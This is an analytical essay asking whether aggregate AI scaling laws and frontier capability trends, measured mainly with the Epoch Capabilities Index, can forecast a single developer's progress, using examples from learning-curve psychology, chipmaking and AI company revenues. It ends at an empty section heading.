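# Do Aggregate AI Scaling Laws Predict the Progress of a Single Developer?

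## Scaling laws, capability trends and what it means to predict one developer

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an AI model's performance to its size and the amount of computation and data used to train it. Such formulas have held over enormous ranges, and developers (the organisations that train the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) use them to plan training runs. In a related pattern, the best scores among released models have risen along nearly straight lines over time for years. Researchers usually find both patterns by pooling models from many developers, so it is unclear how much we can learn from them about any one developer.

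A forecaster in mid-2025 who knew only the group's trend and each developer's position could still estimate where Meta and Anthropic would be a year later. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a convenient measure for this. It is a single scale that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). An early Epoch AI table puts Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, at 133.6 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May, at 139.9. OpenAI's o3 has 144.3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro has 146.2. Epoch AI estimated that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year. The simplest forecast adds 14 points to each developer's score, which puts Meta at about 148 by April 2026 and Anthropic at about 154 by May.

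Meta did better than that. It released a new model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, according to the date on Meta AI's *Introducing Muse Spark*. Tech Jack Solutions' *Meta's Muse Spark Scores 154 on Epoch AI's Index* reports a score of 154, which was four points below the best on the index that week. It also places Muse Spark close to Claude 4.6, so the lazy forecast looked about right for Anthropic that spring. The forecast looked worse by autumn. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, while a gain of 14 points a year from Claude Opus 4 would give a little under 160.

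Whether prediction errors of four or six points are large depends on what a point represents and whether a model's score stays the same over time.

### Compute, loss and the S-shaped curve

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rough estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

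The best-known scaling laws predict pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Lower is better. In the simplest version, loss L falls as a power of compute C:

L = a × C^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that researchers estimate from training runs of different sizes. The exponent b is small, and early fits to language models put it at about 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of 11%. Each further tenfold increase takes 11% off what remains, so halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Many later fits add a constant to the formula to account for the part of text that no model could predict.

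People mostly want to know what a model can do, though, and for that they look at benchmark scores. These can't follow a straight line for long, because they stop at 100%. GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, in March 2023, so no later model could gain more than eight percentage points, however much better it was. A benchmark can also be too hard to separate models. GPT-4 got 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, and much weaker models would have scored about the same.

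The usual remedy is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% means even odds and a logit of 0. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1 and the logit is 2.2, and at 99% the odds are 99 to 1 and the logit is 4.6. Going from 90% to 99% therefore raises the logit slightly more than going from 50% to 90%. In a model with a logit link, the logit of the score changes linearly with capability or with the logarithm of compute. The score itself then follows an S-shaped curve that is flat near zero, steep in the middle and flat again near the top.

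### How the ECI works

The ECI borrows from item response theory, which psychometricians developed for human tests. They give each person an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimate both together from who answered what correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put AI models in the place of the people and whole benchmarks in the place of the questions. Their formula is

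score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is the S-shaped curve that undoes the logit. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α_b sets how fast scores rise around that point: a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep curve, and one that mixes easy and hard tasks a shallow one. Suppose a benchmark has difficulty 2 and slope 3. A model with capability 1.5 should get about 18% on it, a model at 2 should get half, and a model at 2.5 should get 82%.

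The method relies on models that were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. Neither GSM8K, which is too easy, nor FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is useful on its own for comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5. But many models in between have scores on both an older and a newer test, and the fit uses those scores to link the tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible pairings were empty. The fit used no dates or compute figures, and nothing in the formula forces the estimated capabilities to rise in a near-straight line over time, so that trend is a finding about the data.

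The units are arbitrary. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does adding the same constant to all capabilities and difficulties. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. On the paper's raw scale, the two models sit at 1.81 and about 2.65, so one raw unit equals roughly 24 points. When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that five points corresponded to about a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time.

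In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. A different link function could fit about as well and would mostly keep the models in the same order, but it would change the distances between them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, lists this "link freedom" among its caveats. It hardly affects who is ahead, but it matters more for judging who is speeding up, because speed is a distance on this scale divided by time.

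Scores also change after publication. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks jointly, so a new result for one model can slightly change the estimate for another whose own results have not changed. Epoch AI listed 41 benchmarks in June 2026 and was using 59 by September, with scores for 264 models. For example, o3 has 144.3 points in the early table and 147.1 in a later one, where the 90% confidence interval starts at 145.3, above the old estimate. GPT-5 is fixed at 150, so o3's deficit fell by about half although the model itself had not changed. Some of that comes from a change of method, as the early table has a separate row for each reasoning setting and the later one has a single row per model.

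The method changed again in 2026, when *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) described a new version with better-justified uncertainty estimates. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) soon found that the new version's results depend on how it handles perfect scores. This choice could matter because the logit of 100% is infinite.

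A gap of two or three points between scores from different tables is therefore weak evidence for any conclusion. Meta's six-point surprise is larger, but a refit could account for part of it. The comparison of Claude Opus 4 with Claude Fable 5.1 has the same problem.

The index also combines a model's results into one number, which hides differences in what developers specialise in. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability estimates predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, but Claude leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks alone. A developer that moved its effort from images to code could therefore gain or lose points depending on which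 benchmarks Epoch AI included.

### Three things that go by the name "aggregate"

People use "aggregate scaling law" for at least three different objects, and only two of them contain compute.

A within-family law comes from models of different sizes that one developer trained with largely the same method and data. Ho and colleagues fitted one to each of three families of Meta's Llama models:

C_m = k ln(F_m) + b

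F_m is training compute, k is the return on it, and b is the quality of the method. The average k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 raw units, or about nine ECI points. This average combines models but not developers. Even so, k ranged from 0.12 for Llama 3.1 to 0.20 for Llama 2, and the paper does not explain the low value.

A cross-developer law fits one regression on compute to models from many developers. It covers a wider range of models, but it has trouble separating the effect of compute from that of everything else that improved alongside it. Later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so if the regression leaves out methods, its estimate of compute's effect will include theirs. Compute data are also limited for closed models, especially recent ones, according to a reply in the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. This is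 a problem for predicting a single developer, because the developers people most want to predict publish the least.

A frontier trend plots scores against calendar time rather than compute. The frontier at a given date is the best score that any developer's released model has reached by then, and the trend is a line through the models that set a new best when they came out. A developer that never sets a record does not affect the line. Llama 4 Maverick, about ten points behind o3, could have scored five points more or fewer without changing the trend. Using the trend to predict Meta's progress therefore assumes that Meta resembles the developers that do set records.

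### What a forecast can get right or wrong

A developer's level is its score at a given date, and its slope is the number of points it gains per year. A trend break is a date when the slope changes. A forecast can be right about one of these and wrong about the others, and with few releases it can be hard to tell which one was wrong. Meta gained about 20 points between Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark. From those two models alone, nobody can tell whether Meta made a one-off jump in level and will continue at its old rate, or is now on a steeper slope that will take it past everyone else. Both explanations fit its April 2026 score, so forecasts for 2028 differ widely depending on which one is assumed.

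Breaks are the hardest of the three, even after the fact. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates one in the frontier trend to April 2024, with growth 90% faster afterwards, while METR's time horizon shows a smaller acceleration that October. To test how reliable such dates are, Ho and colleagues generated artificial data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. With moderate noise, and with all models speeding up together, their method detected the change within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in data that had none. They recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation. These tests were for the frontier, where the estimate draws on models from many developers, whereas a single developer may release only a handful of major models a year.

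Seeing a break in advance is even harder. Ho and colleagues extended the frontier line from the start of September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and there had been no sign of them in the earlier scores. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering.

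Forecasts also differ in what they assume. A conditional forecast takes a developer's future compute as given. For example, it might estimate the score of Meta's next model if Meta trains it with a certain number of FLOP. An unconditional forecast must also estimate the compute. Within-family and cross-developer laws produce only conditional forecasts until someone supplies a compute figure. Extending a frontier trend doesn't require a compute figure, but it assumes that the factors driving the trend will keep growing as they have. Ho and colleagues say that their extrapolation leaves these factors out.

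Their estimates allow a rough calculation of how much this matters. Besides k, they estimated how fast b rises each year among frontier models, which is the part of progress due to better methods at fixed compute. The Llama 2 value of k implies 0.26 raw units a year, and the Llama 3.1 value implies 0.40. Combining each pair gives the expected gain over one year, here in approximate ECI points:

| Growth in training compute over the year | Using the Llama 2 estimates | Using the Llama 3.1 estimates |
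|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 |
| Sixfold | 15 | 15 |
| Hundredfold | 28 | 23 |

The columns agree in the middle row because both splits come from the same history, in which the paper's figures imply that compute grew about sixfold a year. As long as compute keeps growing at that pace, an error in dividing the credit between compute and methods cancels out, and the forecast stays close to the frontier trend's 14 points. The error no longer cancels out for a developer that spends far more or far less than usual. In the outer rows, the columns differ by four or five points even when compute is known, which is about as large as the lazy forecast's error for Anthropic. If the forecaster also has to guess compute growth, the range is 6 to 28 points.

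## How a smooth group curve can arise from unlike members

Adding 14 points a year to Meta's score applies a group's trend to one of its members. That may be a good guess, but a group curve can be regular for reasons that have little to do with how any member behaves. Psychologists discovered this about a law of learning that many of them had accepted for decades. The possible errors depend on whether researchers average the members, take the best of them, or add them up.

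### Averaging

Suppose the students in a class are learning foreign vocabulary. Student i begins by getting every word wrong, and the chance of an error then falls exponentially with study time t:

p_i(t) = e^(−λ_i t)

Here λ_i is the student's learning rate. Each hour of study removes the same fraction of the remaining errors, so in relative terms no student ever slows down. But some students learn faster than others. Suppose their rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers with a shape k and a scale θ:

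f(λ) = λ^(k−1) e^(−λ/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k)

Γ(k) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To get the class average, multiply the error at each rate by how common that rate is, and integrate over all rates from zero to infinity:

average error = ∫ e^(−λt) f(λ) dλ = [1 / (Γ(k) θ^k)] × ∫ λ^(k−1) e^(−λ(t + 1/θ)) dλ

The last integral is a standard one and equals Γ(k) / (t + 1/θ)^k. The two Γ(k) terms cancel, which leaves

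average error = (1 + θt)^(−k)

The average error follows an exact power law, although no individual student's error does. The fast students soon stop making errors, so the slow ones account for a growing share of those that remain. The average therefore falls at a relative rate of kθ / (1 + θt), which shrinks over time, while each student's own rate stays constant. If k and θ are both 1, the average error after nine hours is 10%, yet half the students have an error below 0.2%.

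*Power laws of learning and forgetting* shows that averaging exponential learning curves with different rates readily produces a power curve. The average stays exponential only if all the rates are identical. Uniform and half-normal distributions of rates have very different shapes but soon lead to almost the same power curve. In simulations with 20 learning episodes, a power function fitted the average better than an exponential did once the group had more than a few learners.

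In 1956, the psychologist William Estes worked out which curves keep their shape when averaged across individuals. *Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, a textbook chapter on modelling behaviour, gives his rule of thumb. Averaging preserves a function's shape if each parameter either stands alone or multiplies something that depends only on the independent variable. Straight lines and logarithmic curves meet this condition, but the function a + b e^(−cx) does not, because c is in the exponent.

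Ho and colleagues' law for a model family, C = k ln(F) + b, satisfies the rule, so averaging several families at the same compute gives another line of the same kind. The power law for pretraining loss does not satisfy it, but its logarithm, ln L = ln a − b ln C, does. Researchers can therefore preserve the form of the law by averaging the logarithms of the losses instead of the losses themselves. Benchmark scores don't satisfy the rule either. If several developers follow equally steep S-curves at different dates, their average is a flatter S-curve, and progress in the steep part looks slower than it was for any of them.

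An average can keep the shape of the individual curves without keeping their slopes. If one developer steadily gains 6 points a year and another gains 22, their average is a straight line rising 14 points a year, which is wrong by eight points a year for both. Estes objected to inferring an individual's curve directly from the group's, but he did not want psychologists to give up group curves. A hypothesis about individuals implies a particular group curve, and the group data can contradict it.

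Research on practice shows how long that mistake can last. People get faster at a task as they repeat it, with large gains early and small ones later, and the standard view was that response time falls as a power of the number of trials. *The Power Law Repealed* (Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort, 2000) fitted power and exponential functions to 7,910 individual learning series from 475 people in 24 experiments, grouped into 40 data sets. The exponential fitted better in all the unaveraged data sets, and averaging biased the comparison towards the power function.

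The difference matters for forecasts. If a learner's errors fall exponentially and halve in the first ten sessions, they halve again by session 20. The group's power curve, (1 + t/10)^(−1), also halves by session 10 but doesn't halve again until session 30, so a forecast based on it would put the learner's second halving ten sessions too late.

Evans, Brown and colleagues later revised the exponential too. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, they noted clear exceptions to the idea that learning always slows steadily from the start, and reported that a clear majority of the kinds of task they examined supported a "delayed exponential". Three of the four authors had also written the 2000 paper, so this is more a refinement by the same researchers than an independent check.

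Averaging can also smooth away sudden jumps. If each member jumps from 0 to 1 on its own date, the average at any moment is the fraction that have already jumped. The slope of the group curve then depends on how spread out the dates are, not on how fast each member jumps. The textbook chapter simulates a less abrupt version with 100 learners over 120 trials. Each learner guesses at chance level for a while and then improves in a straight line. The average rises smoothly from the first trial and looks almost identical to results that Hayes published in 1953 for rats learning to tell bright from dark. Developers that adopt a new training method in different months could produce the same kind of smooth average.

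### Taking the maximum

A frontier trend involves no averaging. Because it follows only the best score, it can be steady while every developer moves in fits and starts. Here are three invented developers that release models at irregular intervals:

| Month | A | B | C | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 105 | 80 | 105 |
| 12 | 110 | 105 | 80 | 110 |
| 18 | 110 | 105 | 115 | 115 |
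| 24 | 110 | 105 | 120 | 120 |
| 30 | 110 | 125 | 120 | 125 |
| 36 | 110 | 125 | 130 | 130 |

The frontier gains exactly 10 points a year. Suppose a forecaster at month 12 expects each developer to gain 20 points over the next two years. A should reach 130 but stays at 110. C should reach 100 but reaches 130. B's score stays flat for most of the two years, then rises 20 points at once to 125, as predicted.

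A little algebra shows which way the errors go. Write M for the frontier and C_i for developer i's best score, so that M is the largest of the C_i. Whoever leads at the start has C_i = M then, and can't be above M later, so the old leader gains at most as much as the frontier. Whoever leads at the end has C_i = M then, and can't have been above M earlier, so the new leader gains at least as much as the frontier:

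old leader's gain ≤ frontier's gain ≤ new leader's gain

Between months 12 and 36, these gains are 0, 20 and 50. So if the frontier trend continues, applying it to today's leader gives a forecast that is either right or too high. Only a developer that is now behind can gain more than the frontier does. For developers that lead at neither date, the frontier only sets an upper limit on their scores.

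The frontier also depends on the number of developers. If their scores all follow the same bell curve, the best of three will average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten will average 1.54. New entrants can therefore raise the frontier even if the typical developer does not improve.

Chipmaking is the best-known real case. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. For decades Intel was usually the first to reach the next step. It introduced its 14-nanometre process in 2014 (by then such names were labels, not measurements) and planned 10-nanometre chips for 2016. In July 2015 it delayed them to the second half of 2017, and in April 2018 it delayed volume production to 2019. Apart from a token laptop chip in 2018, buyers could not get 10-nanometre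 chips from Intel until 2019.

Meanwhile TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other companies, shipped 10-nanometre chips in 2017. It began volume production of its 7-nanometre process in April 2018, and Apple was selling phones with those chips by September. On nominal figures for dense logic circuits, Intel's 14-nanometre process fitted about 37 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's processes from 2017, 2018 and 2020 fitted about 52, 91 and 171 million. The best available density rose about four and a half times in six years, doubling about every 2.7 years, which was slower than Moore's pace but without a long pause. Intel's density did not change for five years, then jumped to about 101 million in 2019. That was slightly above TSMC's 7-nanometre process on paper, but TSMC was well ahead again a year later.

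In 2018, the chips Intel sold in volume were still made with essentially its 2014 process. Applying Moore's two-year doubling to Intel in 2014 would have predicted four times the transistor density by then.

### Changing shares

Adding members up causes a different problem: the total can speed up although no member does. Let developer i have revenue growing at a constant rate g_i, and let w_i be its share of total revenue. The total's growth rate is the weighted average g = Σ w_i g_i. A developer that grows faster than the total gains share, at the rate w_i (g_i − g). Since nothing but the shares is changing, the total's growth rate changes at the rate

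dg/dt = Σ w_i (g_i − g) g_i = Σ w_i (g_i − g)²

The second step works because the shares' gains and losses add up to zero. A sum of squares can't be negative, so whenever the members' rates differ, the total's growth rate rises towards that of the fastest member.

The revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic looked like a case of this in early 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd estimated that frontier AI revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and he attributed the rising growth rate to Anthropic's increasing share of the total. In the Epoch AI newsletter *An update on AI’s most important number*, You and Bye (2026) later found almost the same growth for the two companies combined (3.1-, 4.7- and 7.5-fold).

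Their figures can also be used to check the explanation. At the start of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $6.5 billion, of which Anthropic had $1 billion. A year later, Anthropic had $9 billion out of $30 billion. Anthropic's revenue therefore grew ninefold in 2025, and OpenAI's grew about 3.8-fold. If both had repeated that growth in 2026, their combined revenue would have grown about 5.4-fold, up from 4.6-fold in 2025, solely because Anthropic started the year with a larger share.

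Actual growth was 7.5-fold, well above that, so changing shares explain less than a third of the acceleration. Most of it came from Anthropic, which had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, a pace of about thirtyfold a year. OpenAI kept growing at roughly threefold. You and Bye combined the two companies to remove the effect of Anthropic catching up. This cancels out customers who moved from one company to the other, but not the effect of the changing shares.

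Todd had asked whether Anthropic, once it had most of the revenue, would keep its old pace of growth or slow to OpenAI's. The quarterly results in the table provide early evidence. Anthropic's first-quarter figure comes from Fortune (2026), and its later figures come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's figures come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026); its first-quarter figure is calculated from its reported growth of 18% in the second quarter.

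| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic ($bn) | OpenAI ($bn) | Combined ($bn) | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 5.7 | 10.4 | 45% |
| Second | 11.6 | 6.7 | 18.3 | 63% |
| Third | 17.0 | 10.0 | 27.0 | 63% |

In the third quarter both companies grew by nearly half, and Anthropic's share stopped rising. Growth of 47% a quarter is about 4.7-fold a year, which matches the pair's combined growth in 2025. Anthropic had been growing faster, but it slowed down while OpenAI sped up, so the total did not settle at Anthropic's old rate. OpenAI's faster growth did not last. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

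The shares are less certain than the growth rates. Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its cut of some partner sales. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's share would therefore be smaller under OpenAI's method.

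Capability scores don't add up as revenues do, but any regression on pooled models still gives more weight to developers that release more models. Uneven weights can reverse a comparison. In 1973 the University of California at Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women. Women did at least as well as men in each of the four departments that the textbook chapter tabulates, but far more of them had applied to the two that rejected most applicants. A line fitted to many developers' models can mislead in the same way if the developers with the most compute also have the best methods.

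### When the group's slope is a fair guess for a member

Suppose a forecaster starts from a developer's true score and adds the group's slope g for h years. The developer's own slope is s, and after c years it changes by Δ. The developer then ends up above the forecast by

h(s − g) + (h − c)Δ

The forecast is accurate only if both terms are small or happen to cancel. Keeping both small requires the developer's slope to start close to the group's and stay close. If the developer's slope starts three points a year above the group's and rises by another six points a year halfway through a two-year forecast, the forecast misses by 12 points.

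To check whether slopes are similar, we can fit each developer separately and test whether the slopes differ by more than noise would produce. The textbook chapter recommends this test before any group fit. It advises against a group fit if the members clearly differ, and says only that one may be permissible if the test finds no difference. That caution is justified when data are scarce. For example, if two developers each have five releases spread evenly over two years, and scores typically land three points off the developer's own line, the standard error of each slope is 1.9 points a year. If the true slopes are 12 and 16 points a year, the usual 5% test will miss the difference about two times in three.

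The same noise is also a reason to use the group's slope. *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits* (Estes and Maddox, 2005) treats the choice between individual and averaged fits as a trade-off between two risks. In this example, a developer's own fitted slope is typically wrong by its standard error, 1.9 points a year. The group's slope is typically wrong by the spread of true slopes between developers. If that spread is less than 1.9 points a year, the group's slope is the better estimate of a single developer's true slope, even though developers differ.

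To check whether a trend is stable, a forecaster can fit a line to each developer's earlier releases and see how well it predicts the later ones. But a forecast can pass this test by luck. Epoch AI extended each company's revenue trend and found that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by mid-2026. Anthropic's quarterly revenue did pass OpenAI's in the second quarter of that year, but its growth had not followed the trend. Epoch AI's forecast was based on revenue growing tenfold a year, whereas Anthropic's growth slowed to about sevenfold a year after July 2025 before rising sharply in 2026.

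Past stability is also weaker evidence than it looks. By 2014 Intel had kept roughly to Moore's pace for decades. It then tried to raise transistor density 2.7-fold in a single step, while TSMC made a similar gain in two smaller steps with the same kind of lithography machines. Intel's step was delayed. A forecaster would have needed to know about that choice and how the engineering was going to predict the delay, because Intel's earlier record showed no sign of trouble.

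## A scaling law fitted across public language models

To compare developers' slopes, a forecaster needs several models from each developer, trained in much the same way at different scales. Public model families usually have only three to five models, too few to fit a reliable line. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) fits many families together while still allowing for differences between them. Its scaling law is called observational because it uses the benchmark scores of about 100 public models instead of training new ones.

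The law relates training compute to a model's general capabilities, and those capabilities to its score on a particular task.

### From benchmark scores to three capabilities

The method starts with a table of scores, with a row for each of 77 base models and a column for each of eight benchmarks. Base models have been through only the first stage of training, and these come from 21 families, including Llama, Qwen, Phi and StarCoder. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English.

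Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, so the columns contain much of the same information. Ruan and colleagues compressed them with principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the first component. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The first component explains nearly 80% of the variance in the scores, and the first three together explain about 97%, so three numbers per model can replace eight with little loss. The first is roughly an overall average, the second leans towards mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

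The 80% figure depends on which models are in the table. They ranged from very small to very large, and large models beat small ones at almost everything, which by itself produces a strong general component. The leading developers' newest models are much closer together, so a general component would probably explain less of the difference between them.

### The two equations

Let S_m stand for the three components of model m, C_m for its training compute and f for its family. Written for scores rather than error rates, the law is

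S_m = θ_f log(C_m) + ν_f

logit(score_m) = β · S_m + α

In the first equation, θ_f is how much capability the family gains when compute grows by a given factor, and ν_f sets its level. In the second, β gives the weight of each component for the task, and α reflects how hard the task is. The second equation is the S-shaped curve again, with capability in place of compute.

All families share the same β and α for a given task, so a model's capabilities are enough to predict its performance on that task, regardless of who trained it. But each family has its own θ and ν, as the subscript f indicates.

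In an invented example with a single capability S, family A has S = 1 + log₁₀(C / 10²²) and family B has S = 0.4 + 1.6 × log₁₀(C / 10²²). For both families, the logit of the score on some task is S − 3.

| Training compute | Capability, A | Capability, B | Score, A | Score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 2.0 | 2.0 | 27% | 27% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.0 | 3.6 | 50% | 65% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.0 | 5.2 | 73% | 90% |

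Someone who had seen only the two smallest models would have no reason to expect different results from the largest. Knowing the task equation perfectly would not help, because the difference comes entirely from θ and ν.

Ruan and colleagues use the same equations to express each model's capability as the number of FLOP that a model in a reference family, Llama 2, would need to match it. In the example, a model in family A would need 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match B's largest model, or 16 times the compute that B's model used. In the real data, Microsoft's Phi models stand out as unusually efficient. Microsoft trained them partly on text that other models had generated, and the compute figures leave out the compute used to generate that text, which makes the Phi models look more efficient.

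The first equation, a straight line in log compute, explains more than 90% of the variance in the first component within families that have a consistent training method. That is weaker evidence of a good fit when a family has only three models. If compute rises by the same multiple each time and the second gain is twice the first, a straight line still explains 96% of the variance, but extending it would underestimate the next model.

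### What the tests used as inputs

Ruan and colleagues tested their law by fitting it to weaker models and predicting stronger ones. In the standard split, they fitted 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2 and held out the other 30. Other researchers had called some of the target tasks, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, "emergent" because performance seemed to jump suddenly at some scale. The three components predicted the held-out scores much better than training compute did. Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

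They also used a fit to much weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out tasks over many steps as an agent. The inputs included GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks, so this wasn't a forecast of OpenAI's progress. The method didn't need GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI has never published. In July 2024 the researchers clarified in the paper that its predictions rest on benchmark scores, not training FLOP.

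These tests therefore support the shared equation, because they show that a model's results on ordinary benchmarks are good predictors of its results on harder ones. But forecasting a developer's next model requires a value of S before the model has any benchmark scores, and that value can only be calculated from the family's own equation. Without data from that family, θ and ν are unknown.

A developer's older model families may not give the right slope for a new one, since returns on compute differed between Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Data from the same developer narrow the range of plausible slopes, but a new training method can still change the slope.

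### How far slopes differ

If every family had nearly the same θ, the subscript would hardly matter. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined this in *AI Cartography*, using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. They regressed scores on the logarithm of parameter count and let the level and slope vary with the benchmark, contributor, architecture and deployment type, and with combinations of these.

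The standard deviation of the slopes was 94% of their average. If the slopes follow a bell curve, about one in seven is negative, meaning that larger models score lower. But much of this variation is unrelated to who made the model. The second column below gives Hardy and colleagues' breakdown of the variance, and the third gives the standard deviation each share would produce alone.

| Source of the differences | Share of slope variance | Standard deviation alone, relative to the average slope |
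|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 30% | 52% |
| Contributor | 17% | 39% |
| Architecture | 13% | 34% |
| Deployment | 3% | 16% |
| Combinations of these | 37% | 57% |
| All together | 100% | 94% |

A composite index such as the ECI averages over benchmarks, so the parts of the variation that involve benchmarks largely cancel out. Removing all of these parts leaves 47% of the variance and a standard deviation of about 65% of the average slope, so the gain from a larger model still varies a lot.

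However, it does not measure how developers differ, because a "contributor" here is a Hugging Face account, grouped partly by whether its models are still available. Many accounts upload fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so hundreds of contributors may be reworking the same Llama release. Grouping by "architecture" alone gives a spread of 34%. This category is based on base design and generation, so it is closer to what Ruan and colleagues call a family. The slopes also describe the return on parameters, not on compute. Two models of the same size can be trained on very different amounts of text, which could account for some of the spread.

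Hardy and colleagues also estimated a general ability from the models' answers to individual questions, and gave its slope a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.53 for the raw scores. The higher figure doesn't show that individual contributors or families share that slope, because the two reliabilities use different variances. Each reliability is the squared average slope divided by the sum of that square and a variance. For the raw scores, the variance is the spread in the table above. For general ability, it is calculated in their appendix from repeated fits to different samples of questions. The 0.97 therefore shows that the average slope hardly depends on the choice of questions.

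Similar differences between model families appear in a different use of scaling laws. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) trained classifiers on the internal activations of models from five families. The classifiers' error fell as a power of model size in all five, but the reduction from each doubling of size ranged from 7% to 24% across families.

### Giving every family the same slope

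Even if slopes differ, estimating each one may do more harm than good. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, criticise Ruan and colleagues' approach for this reason. They argue that separate scaling coefficients for every family and benchmark make the model hard to interpret and its predictions weak. Their own version gives each family its own level on four skills but makes all families share the slopes:

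skill of model i = level of its family + shared slopes × (size and data of model i)

The researchers had little choice but to share slopes across families. They count a fine-tuned version of a family as a separate family, so their 285 models fall into 170 families. That averages fewer than two models per family, which is too few to fit a separate slope for each. They list slopes that vary by family as future work. *Sloth* (2024), by some of the same researchers, also shared information across families and benchmarks, on the grounds that a single law typically fails to predict all models.

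Cai and colleagues tested their scaling law by withholding large models such as Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and Yi 1.5 34B, fitting the law to the rest, and calculating 95% prediction intervals for the withheld models' scores. Nearly all the intervals contained the true score. They were narrow on most of the 12 benchmarks but wide on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. The fit included smaller models from the same family as each withheld model. The result is therefore good evidence that a family's known level and a shared slope can predict the scores of a larger model in that family, but it does not show how well the method would work on a family left out of the fit.

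Cai and colleagues also include model size and the amount of training text as separate variables. In their fit, mathematics skill has a coefficient of 0.77 on the logarithm of the amount of text and 0.43 on the logarithm of model size, while common sense has coefficients of 0.38 and 0.84. Two developers with the same compute and equally good methods could therefore produce models with different strengths if one trained a large model on less text and the other trained a smaller model on more. A law that uses only total compute would make the same prediction for both.

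### Forecasting the best attainable score

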